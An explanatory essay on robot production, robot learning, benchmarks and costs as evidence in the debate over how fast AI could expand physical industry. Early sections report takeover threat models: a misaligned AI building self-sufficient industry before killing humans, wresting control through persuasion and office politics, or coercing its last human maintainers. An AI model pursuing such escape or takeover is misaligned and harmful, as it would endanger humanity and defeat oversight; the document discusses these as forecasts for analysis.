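# Robot production and factory automation as evidence on how fast AI could expand physical industry

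## The disagreement over how fast AI could build things

Robots and automated factories let artificial intelligence (AI) do physical work. Programmable arms have welded and lifted in factories for about sixty years, and several companies now sell humanoid robots. Forecasters who disagree about how fast AI could expand physical industry look at how many of these machines exist, how well they work and how quickly industry can make more. Some forecasters think a sufficiently capable AI could multiply the world's robots, factories and power plants within a few years of arriving. Others think the same growth would take decades, however capable the AI, because hardware, construction and repair would slow it down.

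### Why an AI would need industry

Every AI system today depends on a very large human workforce. People mine the quartz that becomes silicon, run the chip plants, repair the power lines and replace failed servers. If they all stopped working, the computers would soon stop too. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has pointed out that few if any robots are agile enough for such repairs.

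Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that has ended that dependence. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she defines it as a population of AI systems with its own mines, factories, chip plants and robots, which could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra and Lee disagree widely about the date in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in *Asterisk* magazine, but Lee does not dispute her reason for caring about it, which is that an AI would have to be able to live without people before it could set out to exterminate them. Scott Alexander reasons the same way in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which presents a scenario he helped to write. In his account, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, could move against humans as early as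 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive alone.

Robot production figures are useful evidence of when an AI could do without people, but weaker evidence of when it could direct them, which could happen earlier in a takeover. In Alexander's scenario, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027 through persuasion and office politics, a year before robots arrive in large numbers, and are not killed until 2030. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI, expects events to move nearly as fast. But in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he doubts that humanoid robots deserve so much attention, since billions of humans can already follow an AI's instructions. Cotra also considers the stages in between. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to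 sustain them. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might coerce them or find volunteers.

### The rapid-buildout view

The rapid-buildout view is that capable AI could multiply physical production within a few years. Its most detailed statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company's AI far surpasses the best humans in every field by mid-2028. The United States and China, each warned by its own AI that the other is arming, create special economic zones where an AI plans production and the usual red tape does not apply. Many displaced workers move there and take instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate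 that this economy's doubling time would be about a year if it relied only on its own output, and that trade with the ordinary economy makes it shorter.

The first robots come from existing factories. AI systems design machines that these factories can make, those machines help build better factories, and the better factories make more advanced machines. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, singles out car factories because cars and robots have similar components. The model is the war economy of the 1940s, when carmakers switched to making planes and tanks, but in *AI 2027* the conversion is about five times faster. *AI 2027* describes that figure in a footnote as a reasonable guess and very uncertain.

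The scenario's figure for 2028, a million robots a month, is twelve million a year. Cotra puts current humanoid output at around 10,000 a year, and getting from there to twelve million takes a little over ten doublings, or about a decade at one doubling a year. The comparison is loose because the scenario includes many kinds of robots. Even so, today's humanoid production could not reach the 2028 figure by growing at the scenario's own rate, so nearly all of the output has to come from existing factories converting to robot production at once.

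Alexander himself is sceptical of the scenario's speed. It allows one year for industry to convert, whereas officials in the 1940s took about three years to pivot to war production. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he admits that he can object only from "vague heuristics", and he argues that a superintelligence would get the money, government backing and factories it asked for. He notes that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The team also did not offer the scenario as its median estimate. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the burst of AI progress that starts the industrial expansion had slipped from 2027 to 2028.

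Other writers have reached a similar growth rate without a narrative scenario. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots which build robots could at first double in number in about a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI labour. They use "industrial explosion" to mean growth that accelerates because automated factories build more and better automated factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

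Both rest on the same argument, which Carl Shulman had made earlier in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Today a country that builds more factories runs out of people to staff them. Once machines do the work, industry can manufacture its own workforce, and growth is limited by how fast the whole stock of machines can copy itself.

These texts differ more than their shared headline number suggests. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later and go more slowly than the growth of AI's mental abilities, and they say that even perfect humanoid designs would need years to reach production in the millions. This is in tension with the figure of a million robots a month in 2028. Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects overall production to take several years to double,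 although robot output would climb from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. His whole case also depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and he says that current systems are not close to it.

### The hardware-paced view

On the hardware-paced view, machines, factories, parts and reliability would hold physical growth to a much slower pace, however capable the AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for a general form of this view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their central forecast that transformative effects on the economy and society will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". In a later restatement in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI brings its benefits and harms when people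 deploy it, that a long causal chain lies between a gain in ability and deployment, and that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. They apply this thesis even to an AI that improves itself, so they directly disagree with Kokotajlo's team.

That argument covers all AI, including office software, but people who have watched robots go to market make a case specific to machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that getting a product to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support won't need attention. Lee's favourite example is Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. When he visited the company six years before the *Asterisk* conversation, the robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great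 deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are reliability, repair labour and thin margins, but says he cannot tell exactly. He thinks Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has working technology but still faces years of building vehicles and winning permits before most taxis drive themselves.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects instead that accounts of an AI takeoff tend to assume a powerful AI would "solve robotics", without specifying what needs solving. The article accepts that much faster growth might well follow if an AI could solve robotics.

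Starship and Waymo may be limited precedents, because they grew with human engineers and ordinary budgets, while the rapid-buildout writers describe a world with neither limit. Binder answers objections about delay by arguing that slow adoption would postpone an industrial explosion by a few years but could not prevent it. That holds only if the delays Lee and Brooks describe shrink as engineers become cleverer and more numerous. Some presumably would, such as the time to redesign a joint that keeps failing. But finding out that the joint fails after 5,000 hours of use requires running it for 5,000 hours or devising a reliable shortcut.

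### Ten years or fifty

In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Most of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Cotra reminded Lee that he had written he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within a decade. In that case, she argued, AI would already have bodies to use, since manufacturers make humanoid robots by the thousand and production is rising. She grants that these robots are not very useful at present, but leans towards thinking the main problem is the software that controls them, as with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the hardware is a problem too. He thinks no robot hand on sale comes near the human hand in touch or fine control, and that a robot's body must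 also last. He contrasts the human body, which works for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days.

Cotra then asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 in successive years. Lee conceded that once manufacturing growth has started, costs and volumes follow a predictable course, but said that durability does not. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week has no economic use. Similarly, nobody could tell ten years ago, when Waymo's software handled 99% of cases, how long it would need to reach 99.99%.

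Lee and Cotra also disagree about how many people the last few per cent of the work would require. Lee expects firms to prefer a cheap, sturdy machine that does most of a job, with a person beside it to bring parts and make repairs. Such machines could spread widely and people would still be needed, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a human for 1% of its work, that human has to be in Chile. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could get by with only thousands of people, but Lee does not.

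Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if every semiconductor worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such skills because automating them is profitable, and that a generally intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also considers it possible that a superintelligent AI could avoid the need for conventional robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

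Lee and Cotra both base their forecasts on judgement rather than a model. Lee calls his a strong intuition from years of writing about robots, and his best example is a low-margin delivery business. Clara Collier, who moderated, observed that the incentive to automate a chip plant is far stronger. Cotra's date relies on her view that control software is the main obstacle, and she says she would want to learn more about the physical limits of robot hands. Both name evidence on humanoids that would change their estimates. Their forecasts of ten and fifty years are not comparable with Binder's one-year doubling, because they run from today and include the wait for the AI itself, while his doubling starts after the AI has arrived and the automation is in place.

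### What the robot figures count

The word "robot" covers very different machines. An industrial robot is a programmable, multi-jointed machine, usually a fixed arm. Brooks describes these robots as computer-controlled arms with something like a primitive hand at the end. The standard count of them comes from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). A humanoid has a head, a torso and two arms, on legs or, in some counts, on wheels. Other kinds of robots include four-legged robots, drones, delivery carts and self-driving vehicles. The distinction matters to the argument because the workforce in Binder's automated economy consists largely of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases, so a count of humanoids alone would miss most of it. Lee still tracks humanoids because they are the machines that might take over the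 leftover tasks.

Statistics also count robots at different stages. Suppose that in one year a company produces 1,000 robots and ships 900 of them, and its customers install 700 of those and scrap 200 old ones. The operational stock, meaning the number of robots in use at a given date, rises by only 500. A press release and an official table can therefore correctly give very different figures for the same year.

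Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A stock that grows by 9% a year doubles in about eight years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.09 = 8.04), while doubling every year means growth of 100% a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years for robot production across all categories, or about 26% growth a year, with large differences between kinds of robot. Davidson and Hadshar report that the latest doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years, or about 12% growth a year. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first describes yearly output and the second describes a stock. Both are well short of a yearly doubling, but that alone cannot refute a claim about what would happen after AGI.

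A better test is to follow the steps from a robot that can do one task to an industry that can copy itself. Robots have to learn manual work, including work with objects and in places they weren't trained on, and do it at real sites for months without constant breakdowns or calls for help. Manufacturers have to find buyers and raise output, which means building new factories and bringing them up to full speed. Those factories need gearboxes, motors and materials affordable enough to make the finished robot worth having. Finally, the machines have to take over building more machines, as well as mines and power plants. The one-year doubling describes growth after that last step. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* come earlier, from zones where people still do much of the building.

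## How robots learn manual tasks, and how progress is measured

A conventional factory arm doesn't learn its task. An engineer programs it to weld one joint, and it can repeat that weld on thousands of car frames because each frame arrives in the same position. Much of the work that people still do by hand varies too much for this. Parts lie at odd angles and cloth creases differently every time, so nobody could write a rule for every case. For such work, the leading robotics companies train robot foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to control robots in particular tasks. A mine or a motor factory involves thousands of different manual jobs. If engineers needed months of recordings for each one, robots would spread slowly even if the hardware were cheap. How fast they spread therefore depends heavily on how much data these models need to learn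 a new job.

### From recordings to movements

Training often starts with teleoperation, in which a person remotely moves the robot's arms through a task while a computer records camera images, joint positions and motor commands. The designer of a set of robot challenges says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that an operator does each task hundreds of times. Delicate tasks can take more. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, that Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace shoes in an easy arrangement, where it succeeded 70% of the time, and 3,000 for a messier one, where it succeeded 40% of the time.

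Each of these demonstrations occupies a robot and an operator for its full length. The robotics company Generalist collects data without robots by giving people cheap wearable devices that record their hands as they work in homes, warehouses and factories. It had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025 and over half a million by April 2026, or about 250 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year.

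Pretraining comes next, and companies differ in what they use for it. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind start from vision-language models, which have learned from web data how pictures relate to words. 1X starts from a model that generates video, and Skild AI uses simulations of many different robot bodies. Generalist trains from scratch on its recordings of physical work, and its newest model, GEN-1.5, has been in training for more than eight months.

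Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how Physical Intelligence's model turns images into movement. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most belong to a vision-language model from Google, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the motor commands. The input is a few recent camera frames, the robot's joint positions and a prompt such as "clean up the kitchen". The output is an action chunk, meaning a short sequence of upcoming commands. The robot carries out some of the chunk, takes new pictures, and the model predicts again. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise (approximately) the average of

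log π_θ(a | o, C),

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded actions a, when it has the observations o and the prompt C. In other words, the model learns to do what the operator did in the same situation.

Imitation works less well when some operators are clumsy, because a model trained on a mixture of good and bad recordings tends to average them. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. They then prompt the working robot for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. The labels let them train the model on failed attempts and videos of people, which they would otherwise have to discard.

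Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on recordings of one task. Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data per task for most of its entries in the "Robot Olympics", the challenges discussed in Scientific American. Generalist says that GEN-1, its April 2026 model, needs about one hour of robot data. Neither figure includes the pretraining data, which a company pays for once and can reuse for every later task.

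The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the successful actions more likely. A robot can outperform its teachers this way. Generalist's GEN-1 model folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and the company credits part of the gain to practice. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that improves performance on precise tasks with a few hours of data. Practice is still slow by software standards, because the robot moves in real time and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt.

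### Whether success grows predictably with data

The errors of language models fall along a power law, so each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about the same proportion. If robots followed a similar law, a company could calculate how much data a new skill needs and buy it. Teaching robots manual skills would then be limited mainly by money, which would support the view that AI could expand physical industry rapidly.

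In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), the company Generalist claims that its robot models' prediction error falls as a power law as pretraining data increases. It pretrained models on different amounts of its data, fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the predicted next movement was from the recorded one. The error followed L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, where L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. More pretraining also raised the success rate in blind comparisons on real robots. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came with more than 550 hours of fine-tuning data.

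However, the formula predicts error on recordings, while a buyer cares whether the robot finishes the job. A small error in one movement leaves the arm slightly out of place, so the next prediction starts from a position that no operator demonstrated, and the errors build up. *Mind to Hand* (2025) also reports a scaling law that accurately predicts error on recordings. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reviews this literature, including Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis of 327 papers. It accepts that more varied data and pretraining bring consistent gains, but finds no dependable link yet between prediction error and success on a running robot.

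Generalist's later tests do measure success rates, which averaged 19% for models with no pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. Those averages match the results for the three tasks on which the company gives a full comparison: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 also differed from GEN-0 in its algorithms and its use of reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from data. Generalist says some tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

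Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) is more relevant to how fast robots could take up new work. The company tested the model on ten short tasks, including unzipping a pencil pouch, stacking two cups and taking the lid off a jar (listed by IoT Tech News). The model succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds with no further training, and 83% of the time after very brief training on five minutes of data per task. These results are striking if the tasks were really new to the model. Generalist says it did not plan the pretraining data around them, but the data includes recordings of millions of activities, so it is hard to rule out that some were similar. The company itself compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

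Independent studies are much smaller and show the same trend, with less impressive results. *Physical AI* describes work by Lin and colleagues, who trained robots on single tasks with data from handheld grippers. Success in new places and with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data, but extra demonstrations in places already covered soon stopped helping. *The Imitator Game* (2026) tested robots on unseen tasks after pretraining on 15, 30 or 45 others. On real robots that were also fine-tuned, success generally rose with the number of pretraining tasks. At the hardest level, where the robot must work out the intent of a demonstration, success rose from 23% to 36%.

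Precision may be much more expensive than variety. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance between them. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N, but the power depended heavily on the fit. With 10 millimetres of clearance, failures fell as N^−0.72, so halving them takes about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With 4 millimetres they fell as N^−0.19, and halving them takes about 38 times as many. The data needed for a given success rate followed

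log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is a limit that the system cannot pass with any amount of data. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. Adding a camera on the wrist or using better demonstrations lowered it.

Much industrial assembly has to be accurate to less than a millimetre, so this result suggests that robots may have trouble learning to build other robots. But the result comes from simulating a standard single-task method, with one training run for each combination of clearance and data. A large pretrained model might do better. Xu and colleagues point out that older control methods reach high precision by calculation, without training data. Factories can use those methods wherever parts arrive in known positions. The difficulty is greatest for work that is both precise and unpredictable, such as repair.

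*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that most robot scaling studies measure how a model improves before deployment, rather than how quickly a deployed robot uses what it learned on one job to become skilled at the next. An industry expanding into new kinds of work would depend on that ability.

### Epoch AI's ratings of what robots can do

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on fourteen tasks, eleven of which involve handling objects. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape and judged its reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training. They excluded robots that follow a script or rely on a remote operator.

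| Level | What it means | Handling tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
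| Pilot deployment | Robots work at real sites, within a limited area or scope | None |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items |

The other three tasks involve navigation, and all are rated as pilot or production. Navigation tolerates larger errors than handling does, since a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course but cannot pick up a glass if its gripper is that far off. Warehouse robots such as Amazon's Vulcan do the only handling task in production, in surroundings the company can design to suit them.

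The industrial tasks come closest to what a self-expanding industry would need, and the robots are weakest at them. In the best furniture demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, a robot at Berkeley holds one type of plank in place while a person drives the screws. No robot had attempted to cable a whole PC. One system plugged four kinds of rigid connector into open ports without a failure, taking 27 seconds each. Flexible cables in a cramped case are much harder. In demonstrations with small objects, a Skild AI robot puts earphones in their case, and a Physical Intelligence robot unlocks a door with a key, taking about five times as long as a person. Neither company showed its robot handling a different case or lock. Physical Intelligence's success rate averaged about 52% across all its Olympic tasks.

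Results on household work are more mixed. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. Its bedroom-tidying model, trained on data from about 104 homes, did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. Robots have loaded dishwashers and wiped counters, but none has cleaned up a whole kitchen after a meal.

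Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer to new tasks and settings is the main bottleneck, and they advise readers to assume no transfer unless they see it. Most demonstrations show a robot that its makers fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Rivière and Denain are less concerned about speed because, although robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, they can work 20 hours a day. They are also fairly optimistic that foundation models can improve transfer. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials to compare a pretrained and fine-tuned model with specialists trained on single tasks, and the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. This is good evidence for broad pretraining but weaker evidence about how such models would handle new tasks, because the model was still fine-tuned.

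Two months after the ratings, Ai and colleagues claimed the kind of transfer that had been missing. According to their paper, π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a robot that had done no laundry folding in the training data, and did so about as well as expert operators on their first attempts at controlling that robot. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. In an earlier NVIDIA test, the first version of the company's robot model never succeeded with new objects. The next version succeeded 15% of the time, or 55% after training on videos of people using those objects. Progress on transfer therefore looks real, but the companies measured it themselves, and the 99% figures still come from models fine-tuned for each task.

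### Language models at the controls

The rapid-buildout view depends on general AI progress carrying over to physical work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) by giving twelve language models from several companies control of simulated robots and one real four-legged robot.

When the models had to choose each movement themselves, they mostly failed. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 trials (5.5%), and several models never succeeded. No model controlling the motors got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The legged tests paused the simulation while the model computed its next command, because balancing requires about 83 commands a second and current language models produce one every few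 seconds.

The team then let the language models supervise MolmoAct, a pretrained robot model that proposes each movement. The supervisor could accept the proposal, change it or replace it. The language models succeeded far more often than before, but on the 40 familiar tasks every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview's success rate fell further below MolmoAct's than those of two older Claude models, because it overruled good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, some supervisors had successes, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of trials. Each model had only 36 trials on these tasks, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

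When Mythos Preview had a simple tool for moving a cursor over the camera image and reading off the distance to an object, its success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The models seem unable to judge reliably where things are, and the tool partly makes up for this. On the real four-legged robot, every model failed to complete one lap of the office corridors, often because it missed a turn or judged that it was already well into a corridor it had not entered.

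General progress in AI carries over to robot control to some extent. On the study's combined score, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and the much newer Mythos Preview got 0.389, with the steadiest gains in supervising other controllers. Fine motor skill still has to come from a model trained on movement. AI systems could also speed up robotics by doing the research, but the tests provide less evidence about this. Berman and colleagues let models write and train their own controllers, with up to four hours for the legged robots, and newer Claude models were better at it. But Davidson, Hadshar and Binder assume abundant AI labour working on such problems for months or years, and a four-hour session cannot show what that would achieve.

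### Whether minds or bodies hold robots back

Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than hardware does, and Lee thinks both hold them back. Brooks's argument about touch supports Lee. As Collier summarised it during Cotra and Lee's conversation, human touch is so intricate that engineers have no sensors that can record the signals guiding a skilled hand. If Brooks is right, more recordings like today's would not give robots human dexterity, because they omit what the hand feels.

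Collier also gave the usual reply that robots can use different senses. Self-driving cars cannot match the human eye with a camera, so many add lidar and radar. Physical Intelligence has gone further and left out touch. The designer of the robot challenges told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but then learned that the company's robots did both using only vision. He says he "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, though a robot that slowly turns a familiar key is still far less capable than a mechanic who can feel that a bolt is cross-threaded.

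Cotra's side can also cite teleoperation. If a person can do a job through a robot's cameras and motors, the robot's hardware is good enough for that job, and it lacks only an AI to replace the operator. Every successful teleoperated demonstration in a training set shows this for one task. The argument is strong for the tasks it covers, but they are a biased sample, because jobs that operators can't do leave no successful recordings. Generalist says that teleoperated movements are slower and less fluid than ordinary human ones, partly because the operator cannot feel any force. An hour of successful remote control also doesn't show that the robot's hand would last through a year of work.

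More fundamentally, Lee suggested that the human hand, which heals when cut, may have advantages over steel and plastic for certain jobs, much as birds have some advantages over aeroplanes. Aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and matches a bird's energy efficiency.

Robot hardware and software can also substitute for each other. In the peg experiments by Xu and colleagues, adding a wrist camera achieved what adding more data did not. Cotra looks right about tasks like laundry, which human operators can already do with existing robot arms. The evidence so far doesn't show whether she is also right about jobs that require fine control of force or hands that last for years.

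### Why robot benchmarks are weak

Robots can't be tested on a fixed dataset the way language models can, because recordings don't show whether a robot would correct its own small errors, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. Robots have to be tested in simulation or in real trials instead. Simulators model contact poorly, and there are so many that a company can pick the ones where its model scores best. Real trials require a robot, a room and someone to reset the objects after each attempt. Hardware also makes results hard to interpret, since motor heat or the position of a sensor often matters more than the algorithm.

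*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a competition for home robots that fetch objects, which its author helped run at Meta. About 60 teams entered, but the organisers tested only three entries on a real robot, and only briefly. The winner used conventional planning with modern vision rather than a fully learned system.

RoboArena tries to spread the work of testing among volunteers, who run two robot models on the same real task and compare them, much as users of chatbot rankings compare answers. Once the ranking gained some prestige, teams began to game it. Some volunteered to assess models but often failed to complete their assigned comparisons, and the organisers now flag models with few results. RoboLab-120 avoids this by having NVIDIA staff run every test in simulation, but NVIDIA's own model ranks first. MolmoSpaces, a third leaderboard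 that also uses simulation, ranks models in yet another order. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, still ranks near the top of some lists, possibly because newer rivals have not collected as much robot data.

Reported results can differ enormously because the tests are so inconsistent. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's estimate that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, while GEN-1 succeeds in 99% of its attempts at selected tasks. Both figures can be true because the first covers a broad range of work, while the second covers only a few jobs that the robot had practised.

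Small samples also make reliability hard to measure. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row, but a robot that fails 1.5% of the time would manage such a run about once in 20 tries. The run alone therefore cannot distinguish a 98.5% success rate from a 99.9% one. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

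A better measure of general progress would be how much new data a robot needs to reach a set reliability on work it has never done. Outsiders would choose the tasks after training had ended, allow perhaps an hour of demonstrations, and run hundreds of trials in several buildings and on more than one kind of robot. They would report the success rate, the speed, and how often a person had to step in. If the data needed for 99% reliability fell from hours to minutes across assembly, repair and cable work, training would no longer be a serious obstacle to rapid buildout. Generalist's 83% after five minutes is the closest published result, but the company chose the ten tasks and ran the trials itself.

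## What robots do reliably at work sites

A company buys a robot for the work it will finish over several years, and a demonstration is weak evidence of that. Demonstrations usually last a few minutes, with familiar objects and engineers nearby, and the developer can film another take if one goes wrong. A buyer needs to know how often the robot succeeds, how fast it works, how many hours it runs, how often a person must step in (the intervention rate), how much repairs cost, and how much of the building has to change to suit it.

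A few companies now publish results from longer runs. Rivière and Denain describe an hour of uncut video in which a humanoid from the company Figure turned packages so scanners could read their barcodes. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot took about four times as long as an average worker. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, or about 35 an hour, with a 99.4% success rate. In a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot then folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% were good enough to accept. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, though operators had to take over remotely in many unusual situations.

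These are all company figures. DYNA's laundry figures are the most useful to a buyer because they cover months of paid work, but towels are simple and uniform.

### What one failure in a hundred costs

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 steps in a shift, such as picking up a part or plugging in a connector, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × (1 − p), and the chance of a shift with no failures is p^1000.

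In an eight-hour shift of 1,000 steps, a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps fails ten times on average, or about once every 48 minutes. It completes a shift without failing about once in 23,000 shifts. At 99.9%, it fails once a shift on average, and 37% of shifts have no failures.

If a person needs five minutes to fix each failure, a robot that is 99% reliable takes up 50 minutes of that person's shift. One attendant could look after at most nine robots at 99% reliability, or 96 at 99.9%. The real numbers would be lower, because the attendant has to walk between robots and sometimes two fail at once. The difference between 99% and 99.9% still largely determines whether a factory full of robots needs a large staff.

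Assembly is harder still, because one bad step can ruin the whole product. If a product needs 50 successful steps in a row, a 99% success rate per step yields 61% good products, and a 99.9% rate yields 95%.

Real failures are correlated, since a worn gripper or a bad batch of parts causes many at once. They also differ in how much work they disrupt. A robot that returns an awkward item to its tray loses a few seconds, while one that jams a production line can stop work for everyone on the line.

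### The cost of a useful hour

A robot's price, reliability and speed can be combined into one number, the cost of getting as much work from it as a person does in an hour:

cost per useful hour = (P + R + S) / (H × v)

P is the cost of buying the robot and fitting it into the site, spread over the years it lasts. R is the yearly cost of repairs, and S is the yearly cost of supervision. H is the number of hours the robot works in a year, and v is its speed relative to a person's, counting only work done correctly.

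In an invented example, a robot costs $160,000, plus $40,000 to fit into the site, and lasts four years, so P is $50,000 a year. Repairs cost $20,000 a year. The robot works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's speed. One attendant, who costs $30 an hour, looks after five robots, so S is $6 × 5,000 = $30,000. The total is $100,000 for 2,500 useful hours, or $40 an hour, so a worker at $30 an hour is cheaper. The robot's price is realistic. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech news article, cites a study by NEXERY that puts a humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million crowns, very roughly $100,000 to $230,000.

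Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $40 |
| The robot's price halves to $80,000 | $32 |
| It works at 92% of a person's speed | $22 |
| It needs an attendant of its own | $88 |
| It works 1,250 hours a year instead of 5,000 | $124 |

Nearly doubling the robot's speed would make it cheaper than the worker, but halving its price would not. Idle hours are the most expensive problem in the table, because the owner pays for the robot even when it isn't running.

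The main commercial argument for humanoids is that they could avoid the cost of adapting a site to robots. Most car plants were built for people, and Centrum.cz reports that rebuilding one for conventional automation often costs more than the machine itself. A humanoid could in principle use the same aisles and handles as the workers. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee points out that people could also adapt equipment to the robots. If cheap, reliable robots had clumsy hands, people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs and still get a lot of value from the robots.

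### Amazon's million machines

Amazon has more than a million warehouse robots, but most of them only move things around. The typical machine slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item. Only a few thousand of the robots, less than 1% of the fleet, are arms that grasp goods or packages. That count comes from Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of Ars Technica's October 2026 interview with Scott Dresser, who helps lead Amazon's robotics division.

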